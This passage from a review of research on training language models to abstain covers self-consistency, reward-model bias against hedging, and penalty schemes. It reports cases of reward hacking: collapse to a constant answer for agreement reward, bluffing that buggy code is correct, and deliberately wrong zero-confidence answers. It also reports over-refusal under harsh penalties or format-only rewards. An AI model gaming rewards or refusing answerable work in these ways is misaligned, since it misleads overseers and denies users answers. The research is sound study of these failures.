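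Requiring 27 matching samples instead of 20 fixed this, but finding that number took labelled data. Qwen's answers on TriviaQA reached 50% accuracy only when 29 of 32 samples agreed, while the other combinations reached it at between 8 and 23. An estimate from 100 labelled questions put Qwen's 50% threshold at 25, with a range of 15 to 31 across different samples of 100, so even a modest answer key leaves a lot of doubt. The Qwen judge did not help identify the overconfident case. It accepted 77% of the answers just above the cutoff on TriviaQA, where 47% were right, but only 59% of those on PopQA, where 65% were right.

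A workable cutoff for how much a model's answers must agree before it responds may not exist. If its unanimous answers on some subject are wrong more than half the time, it should decline to give any of them, but training that uses its own vote to assign reward would reinforce them all.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied such errors. They called an error self-consistent if 15 further samples all had the same meaning as the original wrong answer. In the Qwen and Llama families, larger models made far fewer other errors, but self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. Semantic entropy, which measures disagreement between samples, separated ordinary errors from right answers with a discrimination of 0.82 to 0.92. For self-consistent errors the figure was 0.36 to 0.54, which is no better than chance and sometimes worse.

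A second model may catch some self-consistent errors. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made such errors. Tan and colleagues therefore trained a probe on the internal activations of both the original model and a second one, which raised discrimination for Llama-3.1-8B on science questions from 0.79 to 0.87. However, training the probe required marked answers, and the failure of Yue and Vance's five-judge vote suggests that a second model isn't always an independent check.

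Reasoning before answering seems to make wrong answers more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared the same Qwen3 models with reasoning mode on and off. For the 32-billion-parameter model on MATH problems, the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem matched rose from 30% to 49% with reasoning on. It rose in all ten comparisons. Reasoning also made the models wrong less often, and the two effects roughly cancelled when answers were chosen by voting. The increased agreement is still a problem for deciding when to abstain, because it makes the remaining errors look more like answers the model knows.

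Agreement is also least reliable on the problems where a model most needs guidance. *Simplify, Agree, Distill* (2026) sampled eight answers per problem from Qwen3-4B. At least half of the samples agreed on an answer for 91% of the 29,434 problems, and that answer was right 87% of the time. On the 9,218 problems where the model was least sure, at least half agreed for only 72%, and the shared answer was right 69% of the time. An average accuracy of 69% is above a confidence threshold of 0.5 but below the threshold of 0.75 that applies when an error loses 3 points.

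The method also needs answers that a program can compare. Yue and Vance treated two answers as the same if they were equal or if one contained the other. That works for "Rome" and "the city of Rome", but two legal opinions can reach the same conclusion for incompatible reasons.

### Fixed and changing votes

Yue and Vance collected their votes before training and never updated them. Some other methods take a new vote at every step, which lets the model influence its own grader. In an example from *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), a small Qwen model correctly calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to an unrelated question about a spinning wheel. All its attempts now agreed, so it received full reward.

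*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) describes the same collapse, in which the reward for agreement suddenly jumps while accuracy on test questions falls. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of imperfect reward signals, reports a run in which the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps. The reward kept rising, and a developer without an answer key would have seen only the increase.

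These methods often work well at first, even when many of the votes are wrong. *Checking the Checkers* reports a case in which only 37% of the majority answers were right but 92% of the rewards were. If the true answer is 15 and the majority answer is 12, a sampled answer of 9 still correctly gets zero reward. This protection disappears as the wrong answers converge.

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) offers a more general explanation. A training step combines many questions, so wrong labels matter only to the extent that they push the model in the same direction. In five models, the errors in majority votes were as unrelated as random rewards would be, and they largely cancelled out, though training with true labels still gave better final results than training with majority votes. On this account, a judge that rejects 11 of 12 answers about former states does harm because its errors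 all push the same way. However, those experiments did not test abstention. When a model can say "I don't know", every false rejection of an answer makes abstaining look better, so even unrelated errors may add up, as they did on NQ-Open.

### Training on checkable questions and hoping it transfers

The remaining option is to teach abstention where there is a key and rely on the model to apply it elsewhere. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, trained Qwen3 models to solve mathematics problems or say "I don't know". They first had to deal with the tendency of such training to produce models that decline everything. Once a model almost always abstains, it produces too few right answers for ordinary reinforcement learning to steer it back. They replaced the usual average reward with

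$$(1-c)\log P(\text{right})+c\log\bigl(1-P(\text{wrong})\bigr),$$

where $c$, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the model should avoid errors. As the chance of a right answer approaches zero, the first term falls without limit, so there is always pressure to solve some problems.

They trained one model at five levels of caution, set by prompt phrases such as "Be quite careful and avoid guessing." On problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, the most cautious setting of the 4-billion-parameter model reduced wrong answers from 79.1% to 8.9%, while reducing right answers by only 3.1 percentage points. This is a far better trade than Mohamadi and colleagues got from large penalties on the MATH problems, although the model had many more errors to avoid on AIME.

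Arora and colleagues then tested the model on AbstentionBench, which covers much more than mathematics. They measured F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if a model declines most unanswerable questions and few answerable ones. The model's F1 rose from 0.472 at the second-lowest level of caution to 0.677 at the highest, and an ordinary Qwen3-4B model scored 0.590. They describe this as "hints of generalization", which seems right. About 45% of the questions were unanswerable, so a model that declined everything would score roughly 0.62 on the combined questions. The published figures average over 20 datasets, so the comparison is approximate, but much of the improvement could have come from the model declining more questions of every kind.

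Other tests of transfer have had mixed results. Liang and colleagues found that their model, trained to recognise unanswerable questions, also declined more unanswerable questions on PopQA, while declining only modestly more answerable ones. *When Silence Is Golden* (2026) trained models on questions about when things happened. Fine-tuning on examples helped them abstain correctly on some other kinds of question, but reinforcement learning made them overconfident, and the paper concludes that abstention is hard to generalise.

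Stated confidence may transfer more easily than the decision to abstain. *CALIBER* (2026) trained models on mathematics to state their confidence before and after reasoning, and their calibration improved on science and trivia questions. The paper treats SimpleQA separately as a more extreme change. Wu and colleagues call calibration a transferable "meta-skill" that does not depend on factual knowledge. That claim is too strong, because their model's confidence was far off on SimpleQA. The model had become better at ranking its answers but had not learned how often they were right, and a fixed confidence threshold requires both.

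Tests like these can't show that the habit carries over to uncheckable questions, because the researchers could measure transfer only where they had an answer key. The unknown-answer questions in AbstentionBench come closer to testing this, but a needlessly cautious model would score very well on them.

### Learning from forecasts

Forecasts are a better approximation because the answer is unavailable when someone asks the question. Developers don't have to wait for it, though, because they can use questions about events that have already happened but came after the model's training data ends.

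In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) used language models to turn about 248,000 news articles into about 52,000 forecasting questions. An example, made the same way from a later article, is who will be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July 2025. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B to give an answer and a probability, sometimes with older articles for reference. More than 40% of the selected questions contained the answer, so removing clues was a large part of the work. Training on questions with the clues left in made the model worse at forecasting.

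With the RLCR reward alone, the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence in about 40% of samples. An answer with probability $p$ of being right earns at most $p^2$ on average, so a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns at most 0.01, barely more than the zero for "Unknown". Chandak and colleagues added another point for a right answer, which raises the value of that guess to $p+p^2=0.11$ without changing which stated confidence earns the most. "Unknown" fell to about 4% of samples, and accuracy improved. This is clearly better for a forecaster, because a guess labelled as 10% likely is still useful.

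On 302 questions about events from May to August 2025, the trained model had a better Brier score than the much larger gpt-oss-120b. Its calibration also improved on SimpleQA and two sets of academic questions, although it had trained only on forecasts. A developer could then have it answer "I don't know" whenever its confidence was below a threshold such as 10%.

This is probably the most promising substitute, but it works only for questions that events eventually settle. Chandak and colleagues kept questions with short answers, usually one to three words, and left out longer forecasts because it is unclear how to grade them. They discarded 60% of the candidate questions at the first check, most often because the article did not clearly settle the answer. That check would keep a question about whether a reform will pass by July but discard one about whether the reform will turn out to be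 a good idea.

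## How raters, reward models and users score an admission of ignorance

When developers cannot check a model's answers against an answer key or a later event, they usually rely on approval from people or a reward model. Whether this teaches the model to admit ignorance depends on how an honest "I'm not sure" scores compared with a confident guess.

### Doubt in preference data

*Relying on the Unreliable*, the 2024 study of how people respond to phrases such as "I'm pretty sure", also looked for the source of models' overconfidence. Base models from the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families expressed doubt more often than certainty, while versions trained on human feedback did the reverse. The researchers then counted such expressions in four public preference datasets. Raters chose hedged responses 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than ones that stressed their certainty. They also chose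 plain responses 9% more often than ones that stressed certainty, so they did not favour certainty in itself.

A plain statement still sounds confident to readers. In the same study, participants relied on answers with no expression of confidence nearly 90% of the time.

These counts don't prove that the hedges caused the rejections, because the responses also differed in content and the hedged ones may have been worse. The researchers also tested a reward model trained on those datasets. They gave it questions about capital cities, each followed only by an opening phrase such as "I think it's". Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Under the usual formula for turning scores into predicted choices, the 5.89-point gap between plain and hedged openings implies that people would pick the plain one more than 99% of the time. The raters' own preference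 was far milder, so the reward model seems to have exaggerated it, although it was scoring fragments unlike its training data.

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested reward models on responses that differed only in stated confidence. They made two copies of each response and added a confidence score of 7 to 10 to one and 0 to 3 to the other. Reward models consistently scored the high-confidence copy higher, whether raters had originally chosen or rejected the response. They also found that models' stated confidence on common-sense questions was spread across the scale before preference training and concentrated near the top afterwards, which training on such rewards would explain.

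### Newer reward models and judges

Better reward models have not removed the bias. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five in *One Bias After Another*, including the one that then led RewardBench2, a standard ranking of reward models. They had the models choose between right and wrong answers to questions in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, then added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" to the right ones. This lowered the models' accuracy by 22.6 percentage points on average. The leading model's accuracy fell from about 73% to 46%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

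The smallest drop, 9.4 points, was for an old reward model that *Relying on the Unreliable* had also tested. Its accuracy was close to chance even on plain answers, so it had little to lose.

When nobody can check an answer, it matters how reward models score wrong ones. A good reward model would score a wrong answer higher if it came with a warning, but on each of four test sets, the leading model did so in at most 10% of cases. An assistant that didn't know the answer would therefore usually get a higher score by hiding its doubt.

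The bias also works against responses that decline to answer. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (Franzone, Noël and colleagues, 2026) first used a general test that pairs each question with a set of documents. When the documents did not contain the answer, the better response was to decline. General-purpose models used as reward models picked that response only 20% to 36% of the time, and the specialised Skywork-Reward-8B picked it only 2% of the time, while random choice would score 50%. When the documents did contain the answer, the general-purpose models preferred an attempt 74% to 93% of the time, so they mostly favoured attempts whether or not the evidence supported one. A preference for shorter responses may explain part of the general-purpose models' result, but not Skywork's, since Skywork tended to favour longer ones.

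Language models used as judges can penalise expressions of doubt even when they have the correct answer to compare against. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) added phrases such as "I'm not sure" to answers without changing their content. Llama-3-8B, a small judge, accepted 95% of GPT-4's correct answers without these phrases but only 48% with them. The 70-billion-parameter version dropped only from 95% to 92%, so stronger judges may largely avoid this problem when they have an answer key.

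Today's assistants behave much as you would expect from these rewards, although accuracy tests that encourage guessing probably contribute too. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of models' wrong answers contained no hedge. The study also included questions that left out essential context. When models attempted to answer these, they mentioned the missing context or stated their assumptions in only 27 of 471 answers.

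### What people make of refusals

Most evidence from real choices concerns safety refusals. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, cites Pasch's analysis of about 50,000 votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' responses. Pasch found that refusing on ethical grounds cut a response's win rate from 36% to 8%. But people may resent an admission of ignorance less than a refusal that seems to judge them.

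*Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found that refusal did little to distinguish chosen responses from rejected ones in the data it analysed. One possible reason is that raters disagree about refusals. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports that they often do, including when a model says that a task is beyond its abilities. Developers who discard comparisons on which raters disagree may remove many of the examples that could teach a model when to decline.

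*When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of how people rate such a response. In the study, 599 people in the United States each rated 18 responses to questions on subjects such as health, law and finance. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had written a correct and a false answer to each question in advance, and an animation made the responses appear to be typed live. Some participants also saw refusals, either without a reason or with the explanation that the system had found too little relevant information or conflicting information.

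| Condition | Correct answers | False answers | Refusals | Satisfaction with refusals (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No refusals | 9 | 9 | 0 | – |
| Rare refusals, no reason | 8 | 8 | 2 | 1.23 |
| Rare refusals, with reason | 8 | 8 | 2 | 1.91 |
| Frequent refusals, no reason | 7 | 7 | 4 | 1.24 |
| Frequent refusals, with reason | 7 | 7 | 4 | 1.41 |

In all four conditions with refusals, participants were most satisfied with correct answers, less satisfied with false ones and least satisfied with refusals. The published differences imply averages of roughly 3.8, 3.0 and 1.4. Giving a reason for refusing significantly improved satisfaction when refusals were rare, but the small increase when they were frequent could have been due to chance.

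Participants rated the false answers as less accurate than the correct ones, and Nahar and colleagues conclude that people value a definite answer for reasons beyond its perceived accuracy. This seems right, but the study doesn't show that people prefer answers they know to be false. False answers averaged about 3.1 on a five-point accuracy scale, just above the midpoint and only about 0.8 points below correct answers. Many participants probably thought the false answers might be right, and a possibly right answer can reasonably seem more useful than none.

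Participants also did not rate the refusing system's remaining answers as more accurate or more confident than those of the system that never refused. They were right not to, because half of the remaining answers were false in every condition. The researchers had assigned the refusals by rotation, so a refusal didn't mean that the system was avoiding an error. Participants never learned which answers were right, so the experiment can't show whether people would come to trust a system whose caution made it more accurate.

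An experiment in *Relying on the Unreliable* suggests that people value honest doubt when they can see how the answers turn out. Participants played 50 rounds of a trivia game, earning a point for relying on a right answer and losing one for relying on a wrong answer. They saw the result of each decision. When the AI hedged only its wrong answers, participants learned within about 20 rounds to rely on almost none of the hedged answers and almost all of the confident ones. Misplaced certainty also did more lasting damage than needless doubt. After the AI had given five wrong answers confidently, participants scored 86% in later rounds in which its wording was accurate. After it had hedged five right answers, they scored 98%. Each version had only 25 participants, and people don't get this feedback on questions whose answers can't be checked.

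Although participants disliked individual refusals, Nahar and colleagues found no significant difference between the five conditions when they asked participants, after all 18 responses, to rate the system's competence, trustworthiness, usefulness and other qualities. A developer who collected one rating per session might therefore see little penalty for declining, but would see a large one if they collected a rating for each response. Rating each response is more common in preference training because it shows which response to reinforce.

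The exception was people who scored high on "need for cognitive closure", a psychological measure of how much someone wants definite answers and dislikes ambiguity. They rated the system that never refused 0.41 points higher than the systems that sometimes did. They were also worse at telling correct answers from false ones. A developer who adapted a system to their preferences would therefore give more guesses to people who are less able to spot the wrong ones.

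The setting limits how far these results apply. Participants had not asked the questions, had nothing to lose from a false answer and could not ask a follow-up question. They also rated one response at a time instead of choosing between two. A patient with a real decision to make might welcome a refusal that prompts them to call a doctor, or might ask another chatbot.

### What training on these ratings would teach

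Suppose a developer used the satisfaction ratings as rewards. An answer with probability $p$ of being right would earn about

$$3.0+0.75p,$$

while a refusal would earn 1.9 at most, even if it was rare and came with a reason. An answer that was certain to be false would still earn about 3.0. There is therefore no confidence threshold below which declining pays. An accuracy test at least gives a false answer and a refusal the same score of zero, so approval of this kind is even harsher on abstention than the tests that Kalai and colleagues criticise.

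As long as raters usually prefer a plausible guess to "I don't know", optimisation will favour guessing. The exact numbers would differ with other questions and raters, and a reward model trained on comparisons would learn a different scale, but the ranking alone is enough to cause the problem. Hedging does better than refusing because the user still gets an answer, but the reward models that Fein and colleagues tested also penalised hedging.

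This supports half of the proposal to use approval only where someone can verify the result, because approval on uncheckable questions adds noise and also discourages admitting ignorance. It also means that adding "I don't know" to the responses a model can give will not produce abstention unless someone changes how the raters or the reward model score that answer.

### Instructing the raters

Human judges in *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* based their verdicts on whether answers were correct, and expressions of doubt did not bias them. Much of the penalty for hedging may therefore come from asking raters which response they like better. A developer could instead ask them separately whether a response is correct and whether its confidence is justified.

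*ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), a method for generating preference data, instructs its grader to assess whether a response's confidence matches its correctness. A response can earn the top mark despite mistakes if it specifies exactly where it may be wrong, while one that expresses only general doubt scores lower. This discourages empty caveats, but the grader still has to determine whether the response is correct.

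Instructions also have limits when raters do know the facts. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) found that overall preference scores gave little weight to factual errors. Even when raters scored specific kinds of error separately, their general impression of a response seemed to influence those scores. The paper suggests that precise instructions, several examples and trained raters would only partly solve this.

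An instructed rater has a harder task when a question cannot be checked, because justified and unjustified doubt can look the same. In the puzzle experiment by Poelitz and colleagues, hedges based on the AI's own uncertainty accompanied 29 wrong moves and 13 right ones. A rater told to reward every hedge would have been mistaken about three times in ten, and a model trained on that rater's choices could learn to always hedge.

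A rater can sometimes check a response's reason for doubt without knowing the answer. If a response says that the documents provided don't settle a legal question, a lawyer can read them and see whether that is true. Franzone and colleagues built this check into their training data. They took 100 questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria and removed the passage that answered each one, along with related passages, so they knew that a response should decline to answer, whatever the answer was.

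After training on these comparisons and similar general ones, an 8-billion-parameter Ministral model preferred declining in 78% of the general test cases where the documents were insufficient, up from 30%. It also preferred an attempt in 93% of cases where the documents were sufficient, up from 74%, so it had not merely learned to favour refusals. Length had been a problem because the legal refusals averaged 12 tokens (words or parts of words) and the unsupported answers 104. When the researchers rewrote responses to make the lengths more similar, accuracy on the legal test rose from 66% to 85%.

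They did not test whether an assistant trained with such a reward model gives better answers. The method also covers only doubt caused by missing evidence. It doesn't cover cases where experts have all the documents and still disagree, because there is no passage to remove.

Developers could also let raters abstain. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) points out that raters who are unsure but must choose may record something that is not a preference. It recommends adding an "unsure" or "cannot judge" option, tracking how often raters use it and not penalising them for doing so. Developers could then leave those comparisons out of training and use them to roughly identify the questions on which approval is unreliable. This would miss questions on which raters wrongly believe they can judge, which are probably more dangerous.

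### Correcting the reward model

Developers can also remove the bias after collecting the preferences. Leng and colleagues proposed two ways that need no additional answer key. One fine-tunes the reward model to favour high stated confidence on responses that raters chose and low confidence on those they rejected. The other leaves the reward model unchanged and adjusts its scores during training:

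$$r=\hat r+2(\hat r-\Delta)(s-0.5).$$

Here $\hat r$ is the score for the response with its confidence statement removed, $\Delta$ is a running average of recent scores, and $s$ is the stated confidence, from 0 to 1. A response that scores 1 point above average gains a point if it states 100% confidence and loses one if it states 0%. The effects reverse for a response 1 point below average.

Both methods improved calibration compared with ordinary preference training. The first, for example, cut a Llama 3 model's calibration error on school mathematics by 6.44 percentage points and raised its accuracy by 2.73. But the second formula has no squared term like the one in the Brier score, so the highest reward always comes from stating either 0% or 100%. A more serious problem for uncheckable questions is that both methods treat a response as good if raters or the reward model scored it highly.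 A fluent false answer that scores above average would get an even higher reward by claiming certainty, so the model would learn to match its stated confidence to approval rather than accuracy.

Fein and colleagues corrected the reward model by finding a direction for hedging in its activations, much as Itai and colleagues did for abstention, and removing it before the model calculated a reward. The average penalty of 22.6 points almost disappeared, and individual models then ranged from a penalty of 1.8 points to a bonus of 3.6. Average accuracy on RewardBench2 stayed at 70.1%.

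The corrected reward models still usually scored the plain version of an answer above the hedged one when they could already pick out the right answer, and usually favoured the hedged version when they could not. Their scores therefore still contained some useful information about their own uncertainty. This could help with questions that human raters can't check but the reward model can partly judge, though not with errors that it makes confidently.

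The right amount of correction also varied by model. In a related test, the researchers measured how well each reward model's preferred confidence label (low, medium or high) matched its accuracy. Full correction raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for one model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for the RewardBench2 leader. Half-strength correction made almost no difference for the leader. Choosing the strength required an answer key, and the tests mostly covered questions with verifiable answers, such as mathematics and trivia. To use the correction for legal advice, a developer would have to assume that a strength chosen on those questions also works there.

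## Whether models learn to decline because it pays

Raters and reward models tend to mark down a plain "I don't know", so a developer who wants a model to say it usually has to reward abstaining or penalize errors. This creates a risk that the model learns to decline even questions it could have answered, because declining scores better.

### A reply that always pays

*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studies reward schemes in which one reply is always rewarded and another is rewarded only when it is right. In one task, a model has to say whether a Python function is correct. If it reports a bug, it must also give an input on which the function fails, which a program can test. No test can confirm that a function is correct, so if rewards are based on tests, an answer of "correct" has to be rewarded whenever the tests miss a bug. To imitate this, the researchers rewarded every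 answer of "correct" without running any tests, so a model that bluffed by calling a buggy function correct was always rewarded.

Let $b$ be the payment for "correct", $r$ the payment for a bug report with a working input, and $p$ the share of the model's bug reports that work. On a buggy function, the bluff earns $b$ and an honest attempt earns $pr$ on average. GRPO therefore favours honest attempts only if

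$$\frac{pr}{b}>1.$$

One of the two models, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen coding model, found a working input in 73.5% of its attempts. When the reward was 0.3 for answering "correct" and 0.388 for a working bug report, the average reward for an attempt was 0.285, only slightly less than for bluffing. Even so, the model stopped reporting bugs within 20 training steps.

The table shows how the two models treated new functions at the end of training. Each setting had a single run.

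| $pr/b$ | Qwen: buggy functions called buggy | Qwen: correct functions called correct | Phi-3.5: buggy functions called buggy | Phi-3.5: correct functions called correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 66% | 80% | 65% | 74% |
| 0.95 | 0% | 100% | 3% | 100% |
| 1.25 | 39% | 97% | 49% | 94% |
| 2 | 74% | 79% | 66% | 78% |
| 3 | 93% | 45% | 87% | 52% |

At a ratio of 1.25, the share of bugs that Qwen reported fell to 0% and Phi's fell to 7% before they began to recover. "Correct" was the right verdict on half of the training functions, and learning to give it for those functions also led the models to give it for buggy ones. At a ratio of 3, learning to report bugs instead led the models to call about half of the correct functions buggy. A developer can therefore set the reward for the honest reply too high as well as too low.

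The researchers repeated the test in Datalog, a simple logic language, where the model had to say whether a statement followed from given facts and rules. They deliberately rewarded the answer "it follows" even without a valid proof. Across seven combinations of task and starting model, no run with a ratio above 1 ended in collapse, which they defined as giving the honest reply at most 20% of the time.

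Honesty also recovered in some runs with a ratio just below 1, because the models got better at the honest reply before they had given it up completely. At a ratio of 0.95, all four runs of one Datalog model became much less honest, then returned to between 68% and 85% honesty. The share of the model's honest attempts that were valid had risen from 77% to about 86%. Four comparison runs rewarded honest attempts at random, with the same average reward at the start, and honesty collapsed in all of them.

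### When the sure payoff is "I don't know"

In these two tasks, the sure payoff was a false claim. Bottman and Oblomkov also ran a test in which it was abstention. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on school arithmetic problems. A right answer earned 1 point, an abstention earned nothing and an error cost $\lambda$ points. GRPO compares rewards only within a group, so raising them all by $\lambda$ makes no difference to training. It does show that "I don't know" is a sure payment of $\lambda$, while a right answer pays $1+\lambda$ and an error nothing. The usual threshold rule, rearranged, favours answering on average only if

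$$\lambda<\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Before training, the model was right on 70.1% of the problems it answered, so the break-even penalty was about 2.34.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Multiple of break-even | New problems declined after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | 0.25 | 1% and 3% (two runs) |
| 1.9 | 0.8 | 3% |
| 2.9 | 1.25 | 6% |
| 9.4 | 4 | at least 99% (both runs) |

Before training, the model declined 2% of questions. With a penalty of 2.9 for a wrong answer, it kept answering because its accuracy soon passed the 75% needed to make answering worthwhile. With a penalty of 9.4, it needed 90% accuracy, but it reached only 80% and 77% in the two runs before it stopped answering.

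At the highest penalty, the model declined even the problems it had solved in all eight attempts before training. Under the threshold rule, it should have answered them, because answering a problem it always solves earns a full point, however large the penalty for errors. The training had in effect applied the rule to the model's average accuracy instead of to each problem. A developer who set a penalty of 9 because errors are that harmful could therefore lose even the safe answers.

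Mohamadi and colleagues saw a more gradual decline in answering in their medical models. Without a penalty, the model got about half of the MedMCQA questions right, which suggests a break-even penalty of about 1. With penalties of 1, 2 and 5, the trained models answered 54%, 21% and 7% of the questions, and with a penalty of 10, fewer than 1%. At a penalty of 5, 87% of the remaining answers were right, above the 83% needed to break even, so the model's selection of questions was still sensible.

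Sensible refusals can be hard to tell from needless ones, as the results on logic puzzles show. With a penalty of 10 for a wrong answer, a model should answer only if its chance of being right is above 91%. The model trained with that penalty always declined one puzzle that the model trained without a penalty solved 87.5% of the time, as the rule recommends. But it also declined 72% of its attempts at a puzzle that the unpenalized model always solved.

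### Why the habit can become permanent

Once a model declines almost everything, it is hard to train it to answer again because its responses rarely differ. If it declines 99% of the time, there is a 92% chance that all eight responses in a group will be "I don't know". All eight then earn the same reward, so GRPO does not favor any of them over the others. Arora and colleagues prove more generally that the training signal shrinks in proportion to the probability left for other outcomes.

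According to *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026), the usual penalty for drifting too far from the starting model may not prevent this, even though the starting model rarely declined. The penalty's pull back towards the starting model contains the same vanishing factor as the reward signal, so both fade together. The model can therefore remain stuck declining even though the original reward still favours answering some questions.

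### What this implies for questions nobody can check

On uncheckable questions, the $p$ in these formulas is the chance that the grader accepts an answer, not the chance that the answer is right. If the grader accepts only answers it can confirm, $p$ is zero, so any credit for "I don't know" makes declining the better reply. But $p$ is close to 1 when the grader accepts every plausible answer, and the model then has no reason to decline.

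Yue and Vance's results with language-model judges fit this account. Abstaining earned half a point. With the judge that accepted 80% of the answers, the ratio of the acceptance rate to the abstention reward was $0.8/0.5=1.6$, and the model learned to answer nearly everything. In the setting with only 35% acceptance, the ratio was 0.7, and the model declined most new questions.

Bottman and Oblomkov's random rewards also resemble those a poor grader would give. A model can recover from rewards that are slightly too harsh if better answers earn more, because it may improve in time. It can't recover this way if the grader's judgments have little to do with the truth.

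### Being wrong with low confidence

The problem remains when models are asked to state their confidence instead of saying "I don't know." *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* describes what it calls confidence reward hacking, in which a model gets a higher reward by deliberately giving a wrong answer, or none, and stating almost no confidence in it.

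Whether this pays depends on how heavily the reward weighs calibration. Suppose the reward is

$$R=a-k(q-a)^2,$$

where $a$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, $q$ is the stated confidence, and $k$ is the weight on the Brier penalty. RLCR is the case $k=1$. A model that tries its best and honestly states its chance of success, $p$, earns on average

$$p-kp(1-p)=p(1-k+kp).$$

A model that answers "Unknown" with 0% confidence gets a reward of exactly 0. For a weight of $k$, giving up therefore has a higher expected reward than trying to answer whenever the model's chance $p$ of being correct is below $1-1/k$. Giving up is never better with a weight of 1 or less, but with a weight of 2 it is better on every question where $p$ is below 50%. With a logarithmic score of weight 1, the cutoff is about 65%.

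The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with each reward. For the HotpotQA questions below, they removed two of the sources at random, so some questions lacked the information needed to answer them.

| Reward | Giving up pays below | HotpotQA: easy | HotpotQA: medium | HotpotQA: hard | DeepMath: medium | BigMath: hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | never | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 39.4% | 32.3% |
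| Correctness plus Brier, weight 1 | never | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 38.0% | 31.2% |
| Correctness plus Brier, weight 2 | 50% | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 0.0% | 31.9% |
| Correctness plus log score, weight 1 | 65% | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 27.5% |
| Correctness plus log score, weight 0.19 | about 1% | 62.7% | 42.0% | 20.9% | 40.6% | 31.4% |

On HotpotQA, accuracy had its largest relative drop on the hard questions, as the formula predicts. On DeepMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, the model stopped attempting the problems altogether under two of the rewards. Some of its final responses were just "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

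An incentive to give up doesn't always make a model do so. The model solved only about a third of the hard problems in BigMath, another set of mathematics problems, yet a Brier weight of 2 hardly changed its accuracy. One possible reason is that this average may combine many problems that the model nearly always solves with many that it never does. The model also has to try giving up during training before training can reinforce it.

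The simplest safe choice is a reward for correctness plus a Brier penalty with a weight of at most 1. A logarithmic score can also work if developers keep its weight low and don't let the stated confidence get too close to 0% or 100%. More generally, an honest model's average reward should always rise with its chance of being right. This removes the reason to give up, but the incentive to try may still be weak. For example, Chandak and colleagues' forecasting model often answered "Unknown" under the RLCR reward.

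Confidence reward hacking would be easy to miss on uncheckable questions. A model that always answers "Unknown" with 0% confidence is perfectly calibrated, so a developer can detect the problem only by measuring accuracy. Without an answer key, the developer would just see a model that had become much less confident on hard questions, which could be what the training was meant to achieve.

### Rewards for looking like an expert

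A model may also stop giving answers because answering doesn't affect its reward. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on yes-or-no legal questions. The reward was based on the number of citations, legal jargon terms and words in the response, but not on whether it answered the question.

They then tested the model on 320 new questions. The share of responses with a properly formatted answer had fallen from 90.0% to 10.9%, and overall accuracy from 50.0% to 7.2%. Average length had risen from 107 to 193 words, and citations had become about ten times as common. Answers became rarer in all 16 types of legal question.

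The length limit may have cut off many of the model's answers, which could explain the result even if the model had not learned to avoid committing itself. Responses could be at most 256 tokens long, and the instructions told the model to put its answer last. In the second half of training, responses averaged 250 tokens, and the reward still favored ones longer than the limit allowed. Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge this possibility and say that testing the trained model with a higher limit would settle the question.

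They also offer a proof that not answering is the best strategy under such a reward, but the proof is weaker than it sounds. A long essay that ends in "Answer: Yes" earns as much as an equally long essay that doesn't. Leaving out the answer earns more only when it makes room for more rewarded text, or when the alternative is a short reply.

The model may still have been able to answer. When it answered, it was right 65.7% of the time, up from 55.6% before training. But the 65.7% figure comes from only about 35 answers, and on a smaller set of questions the model got one of five right.

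Their proposed remedies include rewarding correct answers, which requires an answer key, and penalizing responses without a yes or no, which doesn't. But on questions the model can't answer, that penalty would replace evasive essays with guesses and punish an honest "I don't know" as much as an evasion. Putting the answer first and capping the reward for length would be safer, because neither forces the model to take a side.

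Rewards can also favour refusal directly. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, trained models to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. One reward was based only on the form of the response and strongly favoured refusals, and models trained on it refused harmless requests too. These were safety refusals rather than admissions of ignorance, but rewards like this can teach models to overuse either kind.

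A larger model judged how often the trained models exploited the reward. The rate for the smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, was 42.6% on clear cases and 48.1% on ambiguous ones. These are not refusal rates, because they also include other exploits, such as describing things not in the image. Comparing responses with reference answers reduced the rates to 25.5% and 30.6%.

Adding a keyword check for visual evidence then raised the figure for clear cases slightly, to 27.7%, because a model could pass the check by naming objects without properly examining the image. Under all three rewards, exploitation was more common in ambiguous cases, which are the most similar to uncheckable questions.

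### Whether a capable model would decline strategically

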